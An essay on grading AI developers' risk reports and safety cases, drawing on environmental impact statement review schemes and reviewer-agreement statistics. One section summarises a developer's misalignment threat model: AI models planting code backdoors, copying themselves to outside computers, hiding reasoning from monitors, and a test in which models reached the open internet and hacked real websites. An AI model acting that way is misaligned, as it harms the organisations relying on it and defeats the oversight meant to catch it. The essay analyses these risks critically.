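# Grading AI developers' safety cases and risk reports: criteria, reviewer agreement and the record of environmental impact review

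## What is being graded: impact statements, safety cases and risk reports

Companies that build advanced AI models publish documents in which they argue that the risk from those models is acceptable. The longest run to nearly two hundred pages, and outsiders have few ways to tell a good one from a poor one. Outside reviewers have begun to assess and score them. Researchers and officials have done similar work on environmental impact statements since about 1990, grading them against fixed lists of criteria, and some researchers have checked whether two people grading the same statement give it the same grade. The more alike the two kinds of document are, the more of that experience applies to AI.

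### Environmental impact statements

An environmental impact statement (EIS) sets out the likely effects of a proposed project, such as a motorway, a quarry or a wind farm, before anyone has permission to build it. The United States introduced the requirement with the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. The European Community followed with a directive in 1985, which the UK implemented in 1988. The UK calls the document an environmental statement.

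In the UK and most of Europe, the developer is responsible for the impact statement and usually hires consultants to write it. In the United States, the federal agency that must approve or fund the project is responsible, though a private applicant often pays the contractor who drafts the text. The writers describe the project and the current state of the site. They predict the project's effects on water, wildlife, noise, traffic and so on, judge which are significant, and propose ways to reduce them. They also discuss alternatives, and in Europe they add a summary for lay readers.

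Planning officers read the statement, as do public bodies with specialist knowledge (of rivers or nature conservation, for example), local residents and opponents of the project. An authority then decides whether the project may go ahead and on what conditions. It has to take the statement into account, but it can still approve a harmful project. The US Supreme Court said in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The grading schemes, of which Norman Lee and Raymond Colley's is the best known, apply to the statement and not to the decision, which can be bad even when the statement is good.

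### Four kinds of AI document

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators, a practice older than modern AI. A safety case has a main claim at the top, smaller claims that together are meant to establish it, and test results or other evidence at the bottom, so a critic can point to the exact step that fails. A case for a chatbot with no internet access does not carry over to the same model running as an agent on a company's servers, because the setting has changed.

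A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, lists capability thresholds and the safeguards the company plans for each. The threshold for automated research, for instance, is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The policy recommends that any developer in the industry that reaches a threshold "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely, which comes close to asking for a safety case.

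Developers publish a *system card* (some say model card or model report) with a particular model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, gives results on areas including cyberattack skills, biology and harmful requests. Anthropic judges, for example, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

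A *risk report* estimates how much risk a developer's models pose and gives the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the company's current policy, explains how it differs from a system card, which mostly concerns what one model can do. The risk report also covers safeguards, includes all the company's models, even those used only by its own staff, and ends with an overall rating for each category of risk. The policy calls for a new report every three to six months, according to an outside account, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

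A safety case also differs from a risk report in that the developer argues for a conclusion fixed in advance, that the system is acceptably safe. In a risk report, the developer estimates the risk, and the estimate could in principle come out high. In practice the two overlap, because a developer that rates its own risk as low has to argue for that rating.

### The August 2026 report

The running example here is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August. It has 186 pages, came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. The company organises it around three threat models, meaning accounts of how its AI could contribute to a catastrophe:

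- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings.** An AI model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.
- **Automated research and development (R&D).** AI speeds up research, above all research on AI itself, so much that power shifts abruptly or people lose control of the technology.
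- **Chemical and biological weapons.** AI helps people to make known weapons or to design new ones.

Another part covers issues common to all three, including a frank list of the company's own safety failures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the document section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic rated the risk as low under each threat model. He found it odd that cyberattacks were not a separate threat model.

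The misalignment section contains the most explicit argument, and its form is close to a safety case. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, lays out the steps. Anthropic starts from the total catastrophic harm expected, after safeguards, from misaligned behaviour in its two strongest models at the time, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It lists eight pathways to such harm, including a model planting backdoors in code or copying itself to outside computers. It then argues that these pathways cover what matters (Claim 7) and that the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low (Claim 8). That leaves accidental misalignment that causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides this into three kinds and treats the risk from each as the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm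 that safeguards would fail to stop.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, and present across many situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

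Claim 1, which is not in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models did poorly in tests of reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving telling details out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is true, finding no sign of a plot is decent evidence that there is none. Part of Claim 5 relies on the same logic: a model trying to cause harm would probably need many attempts, many of those would happen under automated monitoring, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then intervene. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, several of the other claims fail too.

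Anthropic thought these claims might still justify "very low", the rating it gave in February. It settled on "low" because, according to the later system card, recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty.

Mowshowitz accepts that Claim 1 is probably true for now but thinks the evidence for it is weak, because it comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. Mowshowitz also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review. I think this is a bigger problem for the step in Claim 5 where the monitors catch an attempt in time than for Claim 1, since nothing in the episode required a model to hide anything.

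### Three questions a grade might answer

Someone who gives the August report a B might be grading its *completeness* (whether it contains the information a reader needs), its *soundness* (whether the argument supports the conclusion) or the *safety* of the system itself.

The answers can differ, as an environmental example shows. Suppose a consultant looks for great crested newts, a protected species in the UK, in a pond that a developer wants to fill in. The impact statement gives the survey's date, method and count, which was zero, and concludes that the project will not harm newts. The statement is complete on this point, but its conclusion does not follow, because the survey took place in December, when newts are mostly hibernating on land. The project may still be harmless, since there may in fact be no newts.

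In AI the opposite has happened, and a report that could satisfy a checklist has turned out to be wrong. In the February report Anthropic described the classifiers (automatic filters) that block help with biological weapons, along with its vetting of the users it exempts from them. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". A reader with a checklist would have found the safeguards described, and the rating followed reasonably from them. But the description contained a major error, because from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on the models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that roughly 50,000 people were involved and that the filters did not run because a label marked their traffic as internal. No grader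 could have found this error from the report's text alone. In August Anthropic revised the February rating to "low".

Outside experts have also treated these questions separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, addressed soundness in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), judging that the February section did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

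### Reliability and validity

In the study of measurement, a grading scheme is *reliable* if different graders, working separately, give the same document the same grade. It is *valid* if the grade measures what it is meant to measure.

A scheme can have the first property without the second. If graders awarded one mark for every ten full pages, they would all give the August report 18 without learning whether Claim 1 is true. The reverse is rare, because a grade that depends mainly on who did the grading can't contain much information about the document.

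The validity of a grade also depends on what it is meant to measure. A grade may be a valid measure of completeness but a poor measure of safety, and it misleads readers who mistake one for the other. Grading completeness is tempting because I expect graders to agree more readily on whether a document describes its monitoring than on whether the monitoring would work. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this difficulty in its framework, noting that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

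### The parallel and its limits

The case for learning from environmental statements rests on three similarities with AI developers' safety cases and risk reports. First, the author has a stake in the conclusion. A quarry company wants its quarry, and an AI developer wants to go on building and using its models. The document can favor that outcome without anyone lying, because the author chooses which effects to study, where to set the threshold for "significant" and how to word a borderline result. Second, both kinds of document forecast things that nobody can yet measure. Third, both inform a decision.

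Planning permission comes from an authority outside the company that wants to build, whereas an AI developer mostly decides for itself whether to train, use or release a model. Some laws do now require developers to publish safety information. In February, Anthropic itself concluded, in its own report, that its AI development passed "a societal cost-benefit test". An environmental statement is also written before permission is given, whereas the August report covered models that were already in use.

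AI documents are also few. Anthropic's series consists of a pilot from October 2025 and the two reports of 2026, and other developers' documents do not follow the same format. By contrast, authorities around the world have received many thousands of environmental statements, so researchers can draw a decent sample to test whether graders agree.

The material being graded changes even within that series. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Between the two reports, it merged two categories of weapons risk into one, renamed "sabotage" as "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and replaced an argument built on four claims with one built on eight. A criterion tied closely to the February text would have needed rewriting six months later.

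Risk reports are also less open than environmental statements, which are mostly public but withhold some details, such as the nest sites of rare birds. Anthropic said it removed text from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) because some of it would help people misuse the models and some was commercially sensitive. In the February report, even the title of one appendix is redacted. Outside experts sometimes see more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the company's internal version, so their verdict and a public grader's concern different texts.

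The hardest difference to get around is that AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk can't readily be checked against outcomes. Once a road is open, someone can measure the noise and compare it with the forecast, though in practice people often don't. Catastrophes are too rare for that. According to Mowshowitz, the upper end of Anthropic's estimates for a disaster from novel biological weapons is about 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of a decade without such a disaster would be about 98%. At a tenth of that rate, it would be 99.8%, so a decade without a disaster would barely help to tell the two apart. A failure in one of the premises can come to light sooner, as happened with the contractors' missing filters.

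## How environmental review schemes were built

The best-known scheme for grading environmental statements began as a set of review criteria that Raymond Colley wrote for his master's dissertation at the University of Manchester in 1989, a year after the UK started to require the statements. Colley and Norman Lee, a researcher at Manchester, published the criteria in 1990 and again in 1992, and *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999) reissued them with small changes. The package contains advice for reviewers, a list of criteria and a sheet for recording the grades. It is meant mainly for planning officers, developers, consultants, campaign groups and researchers, and people have adapted it for countries including Hungary, Malaysia and Tanzania.

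### What Lee and Colley wanted from a criterion

Lee and colleagues set out six requirements. As far as possible:

- each criterion should be well defined and unambiguous;
- reviewers should be able to apply it fairly consistently and objectively;
- it should do a job that no other criterion does;
- it should matter enough to affect the final grade;
- there should be as few criteria as possible, so long as they cover everything essential under the European directive, the UK regulations and good international practice;
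- people without specialist environmental training should be able to use them, provided they know the regulations and the basic methods of impact assessment.

Review criteria should cover what matters, and reviewers should be able to agree on how to judge them, but these requirements can conflict. Lee and Colley included a criterion that a map should clearly show where the site is, and two reviewers will rarely disagree about that. They also included one that the statement should be unbiased and should not lobby for a point of view. Bias matters far more than a missing map, but it is much harder to judge consistently.

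The scheme's developers dealt with ambiguity by trial and error. At each stage of development, two or more people separately graded the same statement. Where their grades differed significantly, the developers looked for the cause and reworded the criterion if it was unclear. Lee and colleagues report "a substantial level of agreement" between reviewers, particularly on the broader grades, but give no figures. Other researchers later measured agreement properly and got less reassuring results.

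The resulting list has 52 detailed criteria, called sub-categories. They belong to 17 categories, which belong to four review areas.

| Review area | Categories | Sub-categories | One of the sub-categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The development, the local environment and baseline conditions | 5 | 18 | Estimate the types and quantities of waste |
| 2. Identification and evaluation of key impacts | 5 | 15 | Use prediction methods suited to the size and importance of the impact |
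| 3. Alternatives and mitigation | 3 | 8 | Make clear how far the measures to reduce harm will work |
| 4. Communication of results | 4 | 11 | Avoid euphemisms for adverse impacts |

The "baseline" is the state the site would be in if nobody built the project. It comes early because the list roughly follows the order in which the developer's consultants do the work, and a mistake at the start makes the later work unreliable. In the example of the pond surveyed for newts in December, the unreliable baseline makes the prediction of no harm unreliable too, and nobody has thought about how to protect the newts. A reviewer could catch this mistake using Lee and Colley's criterion that the methods used to study the site should be appropriate, but would have to know that newts hibernate on land. The package is for people who may not know this.

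### Grades, and how reviewers combine them

A reviewer gives every sub-category one of six letters or marks it "not applicable". The letters have the following meanings, slightly shortened:

| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A | Well performed, with nothing important left incomplete |
| B | Generally satisfactory, with only minor omissions and inadequacies |
| C | Just satisfactory despite omissions or inadequacies |
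| D | Parts are well attempted, but just unsatisfactory as a whole |
| E | Not satisfactory, with significant omissions or inadequacies |
| F | Very unsatisfactory, with important tasks done poorly or not at all |

The most important boundary, between C and D, separates satisfactory topics from unsatisfactory ones. A topic is satisfactory if the statement gives a decision-maker enough information to make an informed decision on it "without having to seek further advice". Reviewers give no credit for length, and a small project with simple effects needs less detail than a large one, so the same two paragraphs on waste might get a B for a car park and an E for a refinery.

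In measurement, an *anchor* is a written description of what earns a grade. Lee and Colley use the same six anchors for all 52 sub-categories. This keeps the package short and easy to learn, but it leaves each reviewer to decide what counts as a "minor" or "significant" omission in, for example, a noise forecast.

The reviewer grades the sub-categories in a category, then the category itself, then the areas and finally the whole statement. Lee and colleagues say that the reviewer should use judgement to grade a category rather than take a simple average, considering how important each sub-category is for the project and anything relevant in the statement that the sub-categories don't cover. They chose letters over numbers to discourage what they call "crude aggregation". A reviewer can still convert A to 1 and F to 6, and some researchers who want to compare many statements will be tempted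 to.

Two people should review each statement. They grade it separately, compare their sheets, re-examine their differences and try to agree on a single set of grades. They also write one or two paragraphs on the statement's main strengths and weaknesses, especially any omissions that need fixing before anyone can assess the impacts. This summary is partly meant to stop reviews from becoming "over-mechanical".

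In Lee and colleagues' experience, reviewing a 50-page statement takes about three hours, and reviewers get faster after their first review. At the same rate, Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 would take each reviewer about eleven hours, and probably longer, because much of it is technical argument.

Reviewers should look for warning signs rather than try to refute the statement's findings or replace them with their own. Warning signs include a task the consultants skipped, an improvised method, biased data without a source, and a conclusion without reasons. Specialists can then look into the suspicious parts. Lee and colleagues suggest that a planning authority could use the package as the first stage of a two-stage review, to save consultants' time and fees in the second.

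The limit is sensible for a planning officer who has only an afternoon for the review, but it makes a good grade weak evidence that the findings are true. The grade mostly reflects how complete the document is, plus any flaws in soundness that are visible in the document itself.

### Grading one category

A single category is the smallest complete part of Lee and Colley's scheme. Category 1.1, the description of the development, has five sub-categories. Suppose a company wants to open a limestone quarry on a hillside above a village.

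| Sub-category | What the statement contains | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1.1 Purpose and objectives | The stone is for road building, with an estimate of local demand | A | A |
| 1.1.2 Design and size | Plans and cross-sections of the pit, but no height for the crushing plant | B | B |
| 1.1.3 Presence and appearance when complete | One sentence, to the effect that trees will screen the quarry | E | E |
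| 1.1.4 Production processes and rate of production | An account of blasting and crushing, but no figure for output | D | C |
| 1.1.5 Nature and quantities of raw materials | Nothing | E | Not applicable |

On item 1.1.4, the first reviewer looked for the quarry's output, found no figure and gave a D. The second remembered that the traffic chapter predicts 120 lorries a day, each carrying 20 tonnes, which makes 2,400 tonnes a day. Lee and colleagues allow a reviewer to accept information that is only implicit in another part of the statement, as long as the written summary mentions it. A C is therefore legitimate, but so is a D if the reviewer thinks local residents shouldn't have to calculate the output themselves.

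The disagreement on 1.1.5 is larger. Reviewer 2 considers the question irrelevant because a quarry produces raw materials and doesn't consume them. Reviewer 1 points out that the quarry will use diesel, explosives and a lot of water to keep down the dust. Reviewer 1 seems to be right, but Reviewer 2's mistake is easy to make.

Each reviewer now grades the category. If they converted the letters to numbers, with A as 1 and F as 6, Reviewer 1's average would be 3.4 and Reviewer 2's would be 2.75 (leaving out the item marked "not applicable"). Both averages round to a C, but the reviewers give different grades without breaking any instruction. Reviewer 1 gives a D because the view of the quarry is one of the things the village will care about most, and the statement says almost nothing about it. Reviewer 2 gives a C because the statement describes what the company will build and how it will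 operate, which are the main points in the summary of category 1.1.

When the two meet, they agree on a C for 1.1.4, an E for 1.1.5 and a D for the category. The sheet they hand in shows only the agreed grades, so unless someone keeps the earlier sheets, nobody will know that they first graded two of the five items and the category differently.

### Essential items

The reviewers give the statement an overall letter grade. They also judge, yes or no, whether it meets the minimum requirements of the law and whether it complies with the law more broadly.

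Lee and colleagues matched the minimum information that the UK regulations require to 20 of the 52 sub-categories. They add two more, on alternatives, once the European directive of 1997 takes effect. If each of these sub-categories gets at least a C or is not applicable, the statement probably meets the minimum, though reviewers should still check it against the regulations. Broad compliance also requires at least a C in each of the four areas.

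Under this *essential-item rule*, good work elsewhere cannot make up for a failure on an item marked essential. In the quarry example, both 1.1.4 and 1.1.5 are on the list, so the statement fails the minimum because of the agreed E on raw materials, whatever the other 51 grades are. If the reviewers had settled on "not applicable" instead, it could still have passed. The quarry's appearance was the main reason for the D on the category, but its E doesn't affect whether the statement meets the minimum because 1.1.3 isn't on the list.

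Reviewers have to consider a failed minimum alongside the overall letter grade, but they don't have to lower the grade because of it, so a statement that fails can still get a B.

The essential items come from the regulations, and they leave out some that a critic of the statement's reasoning would choose. The list includes the data used to estimate the main impacts, but not the suitability of the prediction methods, evidence that the measures to reduce harm will work, or freedom from bias. Lee and colleagues admit that turning the legal text into criteria is "problematic", and their own version seems to contain a mistake. They say that a statement will normally need data on the expected quantities of waste, but their list includes only the sub-category on how the developer will handle the waste (1.3.2), not the one on how much there will be (1.3.1).

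In a later adaptation, much depends on which criteria are marked as essential. *Procedures for Reviewing EIA Reports* (2002) is based on the 1990 package and a Zimbabwean training manual. It is a handout in a United Nations training manual that the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) distributes. Two asterisks mark the essential criteria. If any of these gets less than a C, its category cannot be satisfactory, and the reviewer should normally return the whole document to the developer for improvement.

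That makes the rule stricter, but the handout also changes which items are essential. The amount of waste and the methods for predicting the severity of impacts are now essential. In the section that describes the development, the project's purpose is now essential, but raw materials and production processes no longer are. The quarry statement would therefore not fail for omitting diesel and explosives. The two groups of experts chose different items as essential, even though one group worked from the other's criteria.

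IAIA is also more open about the limits of such a review. It says the tables are "not sufficient on their own" and that someone should also check the document against the law, assess its scientific and technical quality, and ask the public for comments.

### The European Commission's checklist

The European Commission published its own checklist in 1994 and a new one in 2001, in *Guidance on EIA*. The consultancy Environmental Resources Management, where Colley was by then a director, prepared the 2001 version. It has 143 questions in seven sections, nearly three times as many items as the Lee and Colley package, and most of its questions are narrower. For example, Lee and Colley have three sub-categories on waste, while the Commission has separate questions on solid waste, liquid effluent and emissions to air, with follow-ups on toxicity, treatment and disposal for each.

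Because the list is so long, reviewers first decide whether each question is relevant to the project. For a quarry, for instance, they can skip the question about the route of a linear project such as a railway. They can also add questions if a project has unusual features. For each relevant question, they then decide whether the statement provides the information and whether that information is sufficient for the decision. Lee and Colley let reviewers mark an item "not applicable", but the Commission made this a separate step with its own column on the form, so later readers can see which questions the reviewer thought irrelevant.

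The next step depends on the purpose of the review. For a single statement, the reviewer gives no grades but answers each question yes or no and, after each no, writes down what further information the developer should provide. For the quarry, the resulting list would cover annual output, fuel and explosives, and drawings of the finished site. An authority that has to write to the developer soon would probably find this list more useful than a grade of D.

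The European Commission also tells reviewers to consider whether a gap in the information matters to the decision, and not to request information for its own sake. For example, a missing detail about a plant's emissions may be tolerable if the plant will need a separate pollution permit later, but less tolerable if the site is sensitive or the public is worried.

Reviewers comparing many statements can use grades from A to E instead of yes and no. The pass mark is again between C and D, but the lower grades work differently from Lee and Colley's. A D is for gaps that will hinder the decision but need only minor work to fill. An E is for major gaps that would prevent the decision and need major work. The Commission's scale thus combines how much a gap matters with how hard it is to fix, and these don't always match. For example, if the only map of the site is missing, neither grade quite fits,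 because the decision may have to wait but someone could supply the map in an afternoon.

The Commission gives more guidance than Lee and Colley on combining grades, including two examples. If a section has ten questions and gets nine Bs and one A, its overall grade should probably be a B. If the tenth grade is an E instead, the section should probably get a D, because the information as a whole is still inadequate.

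The usual rules would grade the second example differently. If A is 1 and E is 5, nine Bs and an E average 2.3, which rounds to a B. If the worst item decided the grade, the result would be an E. The Commission's answer falls between the two and is a failing grade. This makes some sense, since one serious gap can block a decision however good the rest is. But the guidance has no example with two Ds, or with an E on a trivial question, so reviewers have to judge those cases themselves.

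The European Commission says the checklist cannot verify that an environmental statement complies with the law, which varies by country, or that its information is technically and scientifically sound. It advises reviewers with doubts about the science to ask an expert. Yet reviewers can hardly answer some of the questions without judging the science, such as whether the survey methods were appropriate for their purpose and whether data and evidence adequately support all the conclusions. A reviewer who isn't an expert will either guess or assume the work is sound.

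The form has seven sections, but the sheet for overall grades has only six rows. It leaves out the non-technical summary, which is the part most members of the public are likely to read. The guidance also does not fix the number of reviewers. *Quality of environmental impact statements and variability of scrutiny by reviewers* (Peterson, 2010) used the checklist in Estonia to find out how much the number of reviewers matters.

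### The Oxford Brookes package

John Glasson and colleagues at Oxford Brookes University developed another package for a study that the UK government published in 1996. They wanted to know whether environmental statements had improved, so they needed a tool for comparing many statements more than for making decisions about individual projects. The package has 92 criteria in eight sections, compared with 52 criteria in Lee and Colley's package and 143 in the Commission's. Reviewers grade each criterion from A to F, then each section, then the whole statement.

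Its structure draws heavily on the earlier schemes, and Lee and colleagues report that studies using it, or the Commission's 1994 checklist, obtained results similar to their own. This suggests that the findings don't depend on the exact wording of the criteria. But the packages are based on mostly the same ideas about what a good statement contains, so they would probably share any gaps.

### Rating the project and the document separately

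All the schemes described so far grade only the document, so an official who sees an A learns nothing about the project. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addressed this by giving two ratings, one for the document and one for the project.

A provision of the Clean Air Act, section 309, requires EPA to review other federal agencies' impact statements and publish its comments. From 1984 to 2018, EPA's comment letters on draft statements included a rating made up of a letter code and a number. EPA's *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria* define four codes for the project's environmental impact:

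- **LO (lack of objections).** EPA found no potential impacts that require substantive changes.
- **EC (environmental concerns).** There are impacts that should be avoided "to fully protect the environment".
- **EO (environmental objections).** There are significant impacts that should be avoided "to adequately protect the environment". The agency may have to change the project substantially or choose another option, including not building at all.
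- **EU (environmentally unsatisfactory).** The impacts are so serious that the project must not go ahead as proposed.

EPA uses the number to rate the document. A 1 means the draft is adequate, though EPA may suggest clarifications. A 2 means the draft lacks some information, which the agency that wrote it should add to the final version. A 3 means the draft is inadequate, and the missing material is so substantial that the agency should publish a new draft for public comment.

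| | 1: adequate | 2: insufficient information | 3: inadequate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Lack of objections** | LO (no number) | – | – |
| **Environmental concerns** | EC-1 | EC-2 | – |
| **Environmental objections** | EO-1 | EO-2 | EO-3 |
| **Environmentally unsatisfactory** | EU-1 | EU-2 | EU-3 |
| **No rating of the impact** | – | – | 3 |

A rating of EU-1 means that the document adequately describes a project that should not go ahead as planned. Lee and Colley's scheme has no equivalent rating. A 3 with no letters is presumably for a draft so poor that EPA could not judge the project from it. EPA rated the project and the document separately, so a well-written document could not make up for a harmful project. A reviewer of an AI developer's risk report could likewise record that the risk is probably low but the argument for that conclusion is weak, or the reverse.

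The impact rating required much more of reviewers, who had to decide for themselves how harmful a road or a mine would be. This is close to what Lee and Colley told their reviewers not to do. EPA could ask for it because it employs specialists in air, water and toxic chemicals. Even so, the difference between EC and EO depends partly on whether a change is necessary to protect the environment "fully" or "adequately", and people could reasonably disagree about that. EPA also lists firmer grounds for an objection, such as a possible violation of a national environmental standard.

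### Why EPA stopped giving ratings

EPA ended the ratings with a memorandum of 22 October 2018 from Brittany Bolen, a political appointee in charge of policy at the agency. The reasons survive in the Environmental Protection Network's *Changes to EPA's Environmental Review Rating Process* (2018), a letter of protest from two groups of former EPA staff. According to their summary, Bolen argued that:

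- other agencies had become better at writing statements and found EPA's comments more useful than its ratings;
- EPA could express the same level of concern in words, including in the rare cases where it might refer a project to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality;
- dropping the ratings would help people focus on resolving problems, reduce confusion and deal with a perception that EPA applied them inconsistently;
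- talking to agencies early was more important than rating their drafts.

The former staff replied that the ratings were meant to get senior officials to read the comments and had never been a substitute for them. Adverse ratings were rare, but they brought projects to the attention of an agency's top management and often led to changes. The former staff said that agencies had cooperated with EPA early because they wanted to avoid a bad rating later. They also thought that the ratings had made EPA more consistent, because headquarters and the regional offices had to discuss them.

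Industry groups had long wanted EPA to drop the grades, according to Venable's *E&E News quotes Fred Wagner on the White House discontinuance* (2018), and environmentalists were worried by the change. Wagner, a lawyer at Venable, said in an interview cited there that the grades "stopped being helpful a long time ago" because the vast majority were the same grade, "environmental concerns". *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements*, by the environmental group NRDC, compares EPA to a school that still writes comments on exams but no longer sends grades to the parents.

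Wagner and the former staff could both be right. If nearly every project gets an EC, an EC carries little information, and an agency that receives one has no reason to be alarmed. An EU can still be a powerful signal, partly because it is rare. This would be an argument for splitting or better defining the crowded middle of the scale rather than abolishing its ends.

The complaint about inconsistency is more serious, because EPA would be right to drop a rating that depended on which regional office gave it. But the former staff say Bolen's memorandum cites only a perception of inconsistency. The Environmental Protection Network asked to see the records behind this and the other claims, and proposed that EPA publish them. In 2019, another group sued for records of why the ratings had ended, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks Info on Trump Administration Eliminating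 Environmental Grades*. EPA could have tested for inconsistency with fairly little work by having several regional offices rate the same twenty drafts.

The former staff also objected that EPA had dropped the ratings before deciding which words would replace them. It took almost five years for a new manual to supersede the one from 1984. In EPA's *Policy and Procedures for the Review of Major Federal Actions* (2023), reviewers again sort drafts into categories, this time four "levels of concern" with standard wording for the comment letter:

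- **No concerns.** The agency can proceed to the final statement without having to address anything significant.
- **Concerns.** There are environmental problems, deficiencies that the final statement should address, or both.
- **Inadequate.** The analysis is too poor for anyone to assess the impacts meaningfully, and the agency should prepare a supplement.
- **Unsatisfactory.** The project should not proceed as proposed, and EPA may refer it to the Council on Environmental Quality.

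EPA dropped the codes but went back to classifying, now with one list of categories for both the project and the document. A letter can combine two categories. "Inadequate" describes the document and "unsatisfactory" the project, but "concerns" can be about either. Under the old system, an EC-1 meant that the draft was fine and the project needed work, while an EC-2 meant that both needed work. Now, anyone told only that EPA has "concerns" has to read the letter to find out what they are about. If Wagner was right about how common the middle rating was, this ambiguity affects most projects.

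### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What reviewers grade | Scale | How grades combine | Reviewers | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and Colley package, 1990–1999 | Document: 52 sub-categories, 17 categories, 4 areas | A–F or not applicable | By judgement, never a simple average; separate yes-or-no test on 20 essential items (later 22) | Two, first separately and then together | Judging whether a statement is good enough for a planning decision |
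| United Nations training handout, 2002 | Document: criteria, categories and 4 areas | A–F or not applicable | By judgement; a document that fails an essential item normally goes back to the developer | One person can do it | Training, and a basic check of adequacy |
| European Commission checklist, 2001 | Document: 143 questions in 7 sections | Yes or no for one statement; A–E for comparing several | No overall grade with yes or no; with letters, by judgement, and one serious gap can fail a section | Number not fixed | Finding missing information, or research on quality |
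| Oxford Brookes package, 1996 | Document: 92 criteria in 8 sections | A–F | From criteria to sections to the whole statement, by judgement | University researchers | Comparing the quality of many statements |
| EPA ratings, 1984–2018 | Project and draft document, separately | LO, EC, EO or EU for the project; 1–3 for the document | The two ratings stay separate | EPA staff, with discussion between regions and headquarters | Alerting agencies and the public, and getting drafts improved |
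| EPA levels of concern, 2023 | Project and draft document, on one list | Four worded categories | A letter can combine categories | A lead reviewer, with specialists | Choosing the wording of the letter and the next step |

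## How far reviewers of environmental statements agreed

In the quarry example, two reviewers both followed Lee and Colley's instructions but graded two of the five items differently. Evidence on how often reviewers disagree like this in practice comes mainly from two experiments in Estonia, an assurance from the scheme's developers and short remarks in later studies. The same set of grades can look like good or poor agreement depending on the statistic used to measure it.

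### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that two reviewers grade the same. If two reviewers separately mark 50 items in a motorway's environmental statement as pass or fail, their raw agreement is the number of items they marked the same divided by 50.

| Motorway | Reviewer 2 passes | Reviewer 2 fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Reviewer 1 passes** | 30 | 7 | 37 |
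| **Reviewer 1 fails** | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| **Total** | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The two reviewers agree on 38 of the 50 items, a raw agreement of 0.76, but they would have agreed on many items by chance. Reviewer 1 passes 74% of items and Reviewer 2 passes 70%. If they assigned those passes at random, both would pass an item 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.518 of the time and both would fail it 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.078 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.596, or about 30 items.

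Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the motorway, kappa is (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

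Now suppose the same two people review a much better statement, for a wind farm. Both pass 43 of the 50 items, both fail one, and each fails three that the other passes. Raw agreement rises to 44 out of 50, or 0.88. But each reviewer now passes 92% of items, so chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18, less than half its value for the motorway.

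Kappa falls because two reviewers who pass nearly every item will agree on nearly every item, whether or not they notice the same problems. On the wind farm, chance alone would produce about 42.6 of the 44 agreements, so the reviewers agreed on 1.4 more items than expected by chance, out of a possible 7.4. On the motorway, the figure was 8.2 out of a possible 20.2. Each reviewer of the wind farm failed four items, but only one item was on both lists.

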